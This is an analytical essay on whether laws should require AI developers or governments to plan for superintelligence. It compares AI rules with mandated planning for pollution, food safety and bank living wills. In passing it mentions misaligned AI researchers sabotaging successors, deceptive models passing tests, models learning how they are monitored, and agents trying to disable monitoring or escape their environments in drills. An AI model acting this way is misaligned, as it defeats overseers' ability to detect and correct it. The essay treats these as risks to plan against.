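American law requires one part of the federal government to prepare for AI more advanced than any that now exists. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must prepare policy for such AI, including artificial general intelligence, and study how it might develop. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, a day before the Super Intelligence Force's report is due.

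The committee's planning duty covers only the Defense Department's own use of AI and military threats. It doesn't have to plan for mass unemployment or decide who could stop a private company's training run. If its report is late or poor, the congressional defence committees could summon officials or attach conditions to the department's funding, but no court would fine the department.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a wider duty in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Energy Department would test advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part in the testing would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and develop options, which could include nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely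 to arise. These duties would be much closer to a legal requirement for a government transition plan. The Sanders–Casar bill relies on a ban instead. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The state laws give agencies smaller tasks. New York's office must publish a report each year from 2028, including any changes it recommends to the law, and Illinois must do the same from 2029. Neither state's AI law requires an agency to prepare for a model that escapes control.

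### Promises outside the law

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 calls for some of the same measures as the Illinois law, but sooner. *'Robust Internal Control'*, NDTV Profit's report from that month, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that signed the accord with Trump. Under it, the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before audits become compulsory in Illinois.

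An auditor or the task force could find that a company had broken the accord, but the accord sets no penalty. The White House could publicly criticise the company, stop buying its products, or do nothing if it favoured the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which is a more promising way of finding problems than an annual audit. An annual auditor mostly sees records after the event, whereas an embedded evaluator could see test results as they came in and ask staff about them. Whether the public learned of a problem would depend on what the evaluator was free to publish. If a company ended the arrangement, the evaluator could object publicly but could not make the company restore access.

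Companies could make both promises enforceable without waiting for Congress. SB 53 already requires their frameworks to cover outside assessment. If Anthropic or OpenAI stated in its framework what evaluators may see and publish, it would have to comply or risk a penalty in California. It could still remove the promise later, but it would have to explain why.

A false claim that evaluators had full access could break California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, even if the company made the claim outside its framework. The law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind would probably not be breaking the law.

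### OpenAI's proposal for a single federal law

In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes replacing the state frontier safety laws with a national one. It calls this "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt rules that the states have already tested. Companies would have to publish frameworks, protect model weights, undergo annual audits and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". That last requirement could become a duty to have an adequate plan if Congress let a regulator reject poor explanations.

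The blueprint leaves that power undecided. Auditors and employees would notice many breaches, and the blueprint protects employees more broadly than California law does. It calls for "enforceable consequences" but does not name an enforcing body or a penalty amount.

A single federal law would have clear advantages because companies would file one set of reports and federal agencies have classified information that no state can obtain. OpenAI says the federal law should build on the state requirements and should not give companies blanket protection from liability.

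A weaker federal law could displace stronger state ones. For example, OpenAI would limit compulsory incident reports to deployed models, while the state laws also cover incidents during internal use. How much state power survived would depend largely on how Congress worded the pre-emption clause. Bonta could still bring a nuisance claim if the clause displaced only laws written for frontier AI, but a clause covering any state action over the same risks might block a suit like the one he has filed against OpenAI.

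SB 53 already yields to federal law and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. Illinois will let a company comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own. Congress could override that condition or adopt it as a national minimum.

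## Whether plans should be required

A national law could go further than state laws and require companies to explain how they will handle the transition to superintelligence. Congress could instead let companies decide whether to write such a plan, or require the government to write its own plan first.

### The case for compulsion

The main argument for requiring plans is that the hardest decisions will have to be made quickly. The AI Futures blog describes a scenario in which the leading company has only weeks to decide whether to hand its computing power to an automated AI researcher that it doesn't understand. If the system is misaligned, it might sabotage the development of its successor. If it is aligned, holding it back would mean forgoing safety research and perhaps losing the country's lead. Executives would have less to settle in those weeks if they had already agreed on the evidence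 they needed.

Planning early may also produce fairer rules. A company that doesn't know whether it will be ahead in 2028 has some reason to accept a rule that restrains the leader, but once ahead, it has a strong reason to reject one. The blog adds that if planning starts late, the company may already have locked down its offices, so outside specialists could not help, and a few executives and officials might decide how much risk to accept without consulting Congress or the public.

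Writing a plan also exposes gaps. AI Lab Watch gives the example of a company that intends to solve AI safety completely and then hand things over to a democratic process. But solving safety will probably take years after superintelligence becomes possible, and by default another developer would build superintelligence in the meantime. Anyone who wrote out the steps in order would notice this gap, and so would an outside critic if the company published them.

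Companies could get all these benefits without a law. The argument for requiring plans is that a candid plan puts the company that writes it at a competitive disadvantage. Investors may dislike a promise to stop, and rivals may learn from the details. If every company has to make similar disclosures, none loses much by being honest. The AI Futures blog advocates binding rules for all American developers partly for this reason, though such rules would not apply to Chinese developers.

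### The case against

A company might stick to a published plan after the plan's assumptions had failed, or a regulator might force it to. AI Lab Watch therefore wants companies to prepare a "playbook" that also covers what to do if things don't go as expected. A playbook is more useful than a single plan when something surprising happens, but it is harder to enforce because a company with many options can usually claim to be following one of them.

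Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, argued in 2023 that a set of helpful measures was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for the time being. He listed alignment research, standards backed by monitoring, careful AI developers and better information security. Progress on any of them would help even if the others went badly, so people could start work without agreeing on a sequence of steps. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic, which stands to benefit from the idea that careful developers are part of the answer.

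His view made more sense in 2023 than it does now that Anthropic's own models lead about a quarter of its research and development. A list of useful measures is little help when two of them conflict. If a careful developer can finish its alignment research only by falling behind, it has to decide whether finishing the research or keeping up matters more, and its plan should include that decision.

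Publishing a plan can also weaken it. AI Lab Watch notes that some control measures work better if nobody outside the company knows they exist, and that defences against misuse may depend on keeping their details secret. A model trained on public text could also learn how its developer intended to monitor it. AI Lab Watch proposes that companies publish the basic plan unless doing so would be costly or would undermine the plan. That exception is reasonable, but companies that decide for themselves when it applies would be tempted to use it often.

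Another objection is that requiring plans would produce paperwork instead of safety. The people who know enough to write a good plan are often those who would otherwise be testing models. The sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but aren't workable. Such a plan can be worse than none, because officials who believe it may not prepare anything else.

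Finally, a plan that a regulator has accepted may become a licence to proceed. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this worry furthest. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a worldwide halt and think the right plans are probably ones that company heads will fiercely oppose. They write that a plan that fails whenever one of those executives refuses to cooperate "is no plan at all". They also argue that Altman could not save the world by closing OpenAI, because his investors might replace him and other developers would carry on.

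This is a strong argument against letting companies choose where development should end, because a company is unlikely to conclude that nobody should build its product. It is a weaker argument against making companies plan for emergencies in their own data centres, because a government that wanted a halt would still need to know how to shut those data centres down safely. Opposition from companies is also an unreliable sign that a plan is good. Amodei has asked for regulators who could stop his company's training runs, although he rejects the halt that MIRI wants.

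### When regulators should require planning

Governments already make firms in several industries write safety plans. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, a regulator requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares it with two more familiar approaches. A regulator can require particular equipment or methods, or it can set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let firms decide how to meet it.

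Requiring firms to achieve a result works well if the regulator can measure it cheaply, and requiring particular equipment works well if firms are alike and their technology is stable. Coglianese and Lazer find that the case for requiring plans is strongest when neither condition holds. Advanced AI seems to be such a case, because nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a model the way they would measure smoke from a chimney, and safeguards that suit this year's models may not suit next year's.

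Whether a firm needs to be forced depends on its incentives. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying it out, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has to rely on the expected value, *E*(*M*). Without any rule, it will make a plan if

*E*(*M*) − *C* > 0

and carry it out if

*M* > 0

This gives four cases. The examples from AI are illustrations.

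| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government needs to require | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Protecting valuable models from ordinary thieves |
| No | Yes | Planning | Looking for faults in monitoring that turn out to be cheap to fix |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | Tests meant to improve a product that show the company should delay it |
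| No | No | Both | A long pause before handing research over to AI |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show how a rule that covers only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a safety measure that the regulator would force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it is better off without a plan.

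An AI law that bound companies only to plans they chose to write would have the same effect. The state laws avoid this by requiring large developers to write a framework and follow it.

Penalties also have to be large enough. If a company's plan requires a six-week delay that would cost it $500 million, and a regulator has a 50% chance of catching the company if it ignores the plan, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make the delay worthwhile. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's AI law is $1 million.

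### Pollution plans

The best evidence that compulsory planning can work comes from a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. It requires firms that use large quantities of these chemicals to analyse where they go and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out and the public can't see it.

Many firms carry out at least part of their plans even when the law doesn't require them to. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. The firms were reporting on themselves, and some may have completed only a few of their projects.

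Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, offers a stronger test. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she used differences between states to study the rules' effect on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the rules reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

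Bui's 2011 working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader group of state programmes, many of them voluntary. Average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a programme, but after allowing for other influences, Bui estimates that the programmes reduced releases by between 11.5% and 12.4%. The reduction was about 24% in states that acted early and 5% in those that acted late.

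Technical help and education worked best. Penalties for failing to report releases mostly had no effect, except for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Bui suggests the penalties failed because regulators had no way to check the figures plants reported. Fees for filing reports were associated with higher reported releases, which may mean that plants reported more honestly, not that they polluted more.

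These results are encouraging for AI measures that also benefit the company. A developer that had to look for weaknesses in its monitoring would probably fix the ones that were cheap to fix, and the government could help by lending it specialists in cyberattacks. But the pollution studies don't show that a company will follow a plan that conflicts with its main business. A factory can save money by using fewer chemicals, while a pause almost always costs an AI company money.

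### Inspectors who could not judge the plans

Food safety rules in the United States go further and make firms carry out their plans. A meat or fish processor must identify each point where contamination could occur, set a limit there, monitor it and decide in advance what to do if the limit is exceeded. It must also keep records for inspectors.

The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. Inspectors looked at one product line, and about half the time it was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

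The Department of Agriculture also struggled, even though it had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. Its inspectors were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell. They could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan would prevent microbial contamination. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

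An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it ran every promised test without being able to tell whether a deceptive model would pass them all. Reviews would also have to be fast. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and revised it in April and July, so a six-month review of the February version would have ended after both revisions.

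Firms can also take advantage of knowing more than inspectors do. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm gains little by including a hazard in its plan if inspectors would never have found it, especially if it is expensive to fix. Compulsory planning is meant to use the firm's knowledge, but the firm has the most reason to keep quiet about the dangers that only it can see. Protecting whistleblowers and penalizing the falsification of test results would help.

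### Bank resolution plans

Large banks face a stricter duty. The Dodd–Frank Act required those with at least $50 billion in assets to file plans, often called living wills, for winding themselves up quickly and in an orderly way if they failed. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans and can jointly reject them.

According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not jointly reject a plan until 2016, four years after the planning exercise began. In 2014, the FDIC had been ready to find several plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve disagreed.

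The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) lists the agencies' April 2016 findings on eight of the largest American banks. In the table, "rejected" means that an agency found a plan not credible or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy.

| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Rejected | Rejected |
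| Goldman Sachs | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Morgan Stanley | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Citigroup | Not rejected | Not rejected |

Ryan, Alix and colleagues (2016), in *Agencies’ Resolution Plan Feedback*, note that even Citigroup's plan had shortcomings. The agencies sent each bank a letter listing the faults in its plan and what it had to do about them. The five banks whose plans both agencies had rejected had until 1 October 2016 to correct the most serious faults. If they did not, the agencies could jointly raise their capital requirements or restrict their growth. If a bank had still not fixed the problems two years after these measures began, the agencies could make it sell parts of its business.

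This is a much more serious duty than publishing a framework. The reviewers could reject a plan, they explained why, and the bank then faced penalties that threatened its business rather than a fee. But the strongest penalty could not take effect until about two and a half years after the rejection, and an AI company might develop several generations of models in that time. Requiring both agencies to agree made an arbitrary rejection less likely, but it also spared Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley the threat of joint penalties.

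Requiring banks to file every year also caused problems. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a longer cycle to give regulators time to review each plan and banks time to use the feedback. The GAO also warned that keeping information about the plans confidential could weaken trust in them.

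A regulator's approval doesn't prove that a bank's living will would work in a crisis, when several banks might be in trouble at once. But regulators can at least judge a living will against many past bank failures, while reviewers of a plan for superintelligence would have no past case to compare it with.

### What would carry over to AI

Chemical accidents are a closer comparison than pollution, because they are rare and can be catastrophic. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators made firms analyse what could go wrong with dangerous chemicals. Firms must also write emergency procedures, train staff in them and audit their own compliance every three years.

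It is hard to tell how well planning requirements work. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that rules against rare catastrophes are difficult to assess because so few occur. The report itself, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, says that claims about different kinds of regulation are too often anecdotal. The evidence for compulsory planning is therefore strongest for pollution, which regulators can measure every year, and weakest for rare catastrophes, which most resemble a loss of control over AI.

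The useful duties nevertheless share some features that an AI law could copy. The most important is a reviewer who can reject a bad plan. A regulator may know too little to judge whether a new alignment method will work, but it can send back a plan that has no measurable trigger, gives nobody the authority to stop a training run, or relies on a year of safety work when the company's lead is three months. That would improve many plans, though a complete and consistent plan could still rest on a method that fails.

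Rehearsing a plan tests some things that reading it cannot. In a drill, a company could show how quickly it can stop its models, whether staff can reach the person in charge at night, and whether monitoring still works after an AI agent has tried to disable it. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it tasked AI agents with breaking out of its research environment. But a drill with today's models can't show how a much more capable one would behave. Drills may be most useful for finding ordinary human mistakes before an emergency.

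Companies also need to revise their plans as they learn. Chemical firms must update their procedures when their processes or knowledge change, which is a better model for AI than annual updates. A law could require a new version whenever a company starts a much larger training run or has a serious incident. After an incident, the company could explain what its old plan would have required it to do. For example, OpenAI could explain whether its plan would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and at what point. Companies have no actual disaster to learn from, and near misses like this are the closest substitute.

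The consequences of having a bad plan matter as much as the review. Bank regulators can limit a bank's growth, and an AI regulator could similarly limit how much computing power a company may add to its training runs until it fixes its plan. Unlike a fine based on revenue, such a limit would hurt a company that has no sales. It would also reduce the danger while the company fixed its plan.

Lawmakers would have to decide how detailed the requirements should be. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort", which leaves firms free to adapt but gives inspectors little to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency requires instructions for eight specific situations, including emergency shutdown. Food regulators combine binding general rules with detailed guidance that firms may depart from if they show their own method is equally safe. This combination would suit AI well. For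 example, the law could require every plan to have a trigger for pausing, while guidance suggested a threshold that regulators could change as tests improved.

### Four ways to design the duty

Governments could require companies to publish plans, file them confidentially, or get them approved before further training. Or they could start by requiring themselves to write plans. These designs can be combined, but they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

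| Design | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Staff time and some loss of secrets | Companies publish vague plans and nobody can reject them |
| Confidential filing | Expert reviewers and secure storage | The regulator doesn't understand the plans, and the public can't tell |
| Approval before further training | Delay, plus a larger regulator | Reviews become a bottleneck or a formality |
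| Government plans first | Officials' time and money for preparation | The plan is late, vague or short of funds |

Publication is the easiest requirement to introduce, because large developers already publish safety frameworks and could add a chapter on the transition. Researchers and journalists would do much of the reviewing without pay. This works only while they stay interested and can compare companies' plans, so the law should require every company to answer the same questions. Publication would do little to stop a company from promising less than it could deliver. It also isn't always necessary, since many firms in Massachusetts acted on plans the public never saw.

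Confidential filing would let companies describe security weaknesses and secret control measures. Reviewing the filings would require a modest number of very skilled people. If six companies each filed twice a year and each review took five specialists two months, the work would take 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time specialists. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost only $5 million a year. Hiring them would be harder than paying them, because AI companies want the same people.

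The government could use private auditors instead, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect have a reason to be lenient. If the regulator chose the auditors and charged companies for the work, the auditors would have less reason to please the companies. To address the GAO's worry about confidence, companies could publish outlines of their plans, and the regulator could announce whether it had found serious faults.

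Of the four designs, only approval before further training would automatically stop a company with a bad plan from continuing. Coglianese and Lazer give several reasons for a regulator to get involved this early, and most of them apply to AI. Nobody has agreed on what a good plan contains, companies have reasons to hide costly problems, and there are few enough developers to review individually. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for the task, checks them later.

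Requiring companies to get their plans approved would delay their work. If the American lead over China is about eight months, as one critic of Plan A estimates, a 60-day wait before a major training run would use up a quarter of it. The regulator could shorten the wait by reviewing the plan while the company prepared the run. It could also approve a range of work instead of each run, so that a company would need new approval only when it wanted to use, say, four times as much computing power.

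Congress would also need a rule for missed review deadlines. OpenAI's blueprint lets a company release its model if CAISI is late, which is a weakness. A short extension, followed by a decision from a court or an independent panel, would prevent officials from either approving a run by default or blocking it indefinitely.

Approval also raises again the worry that a plan could become a licence to proceed. After an accident, a company would point out that the government had accepted its plan, and the officials who approved it would be reluctant to admit a mistake. The law could reduce these problems by stating that approval covers only specified training runs, lapses when new evidence appears and gives no protection from liability. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object, because they would regard any system for approving steps towards superintelligence as permitting something that should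 not happen.

Requiring government to plan first would avoid some of these problems. No company would have to reveal a secret, and officials could start before anyone has worked out how to judge an alignment method. Only governments can decide who may order a halt, what to offer China, or how to keep hospitals running if a widely used model has to be switched off. Two federal reports on advanced AI are already due in early 2027, though neither has to cover all of these decisions.

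Officials who plan without information from the companies may prepare for the wrong emergency. The AI Futures blog describes a company that keeps the government uninformed until it has a superhuman AI researcher, then calls the president at midnight to ask for help. According to the blog, a government taken by surprise is unlikely to respond well. Government planning therefore requires at least some confidential reporting by companies, even if companies don't have to write their own plans until later.

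Enforcement is also harder against a government. No regulator can limit the White House's growth as it could a company's, and a president who dislikes the plan can ignore it. Congress could make part of an agency's budget depend on delivering the plan by a set date, and could send the GAO to watch officials rehearse it. The GAO has already identified weaknesses in meat inspections and in the secrecy of bank plans. If it published where the rehearsal failed, leaving out anything useful to an attacker, officials would find it harder to present an unworkable plan as workable.
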